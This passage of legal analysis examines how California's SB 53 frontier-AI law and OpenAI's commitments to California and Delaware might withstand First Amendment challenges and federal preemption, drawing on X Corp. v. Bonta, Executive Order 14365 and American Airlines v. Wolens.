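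A developer could also challenge the duty to publish a framework. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. The court thought the law forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. Whether an evaluator examined a model is more clearly a factual question, but how a company defines an unacceptable risk may not be. If a court struck down the duty to publish, the ban on false statements could survive, because SB 53 keeps its other parts in force if one is invalid.

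Federal law might override all three state laws. In July 2025 the Trump administration told agencies to limit some AI funding for states whose rules could make that funding less effective, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Trump's December order on a national AI standard, Executive Order 14365, directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Unless Congress passes a new statute, the department would need to persuade a judge that SB 53 conflicts with an existing federal statute or with the Constitution.

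SB 53 partly provides for federal preemption. It does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the Office of Emergency Services may let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard. A developer that chose the federal standard and failed to meet it would violate SB 53, so California's attorney general could still sue. This option does not extend to the provisions on frameworks and false statements, which California could enforce only if Congress did not preempt them.

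OpenAI's undertakings might survive federal preemption even if SB 53 did not. In *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995), members of the airline's frequent-flyer program sued after it changed the program's terms. The Supreme Court held that the federal law deregulating airlines barred their claims under a state consumer fraud statute but not their breach-of-contract claim, because the airline had chosen to make the promise. A court could apply the same reasoning to OpenAI's promises to California and Delaware, though OpenAI would answer that it made them because regulators in those states could have blocked its restructuring.
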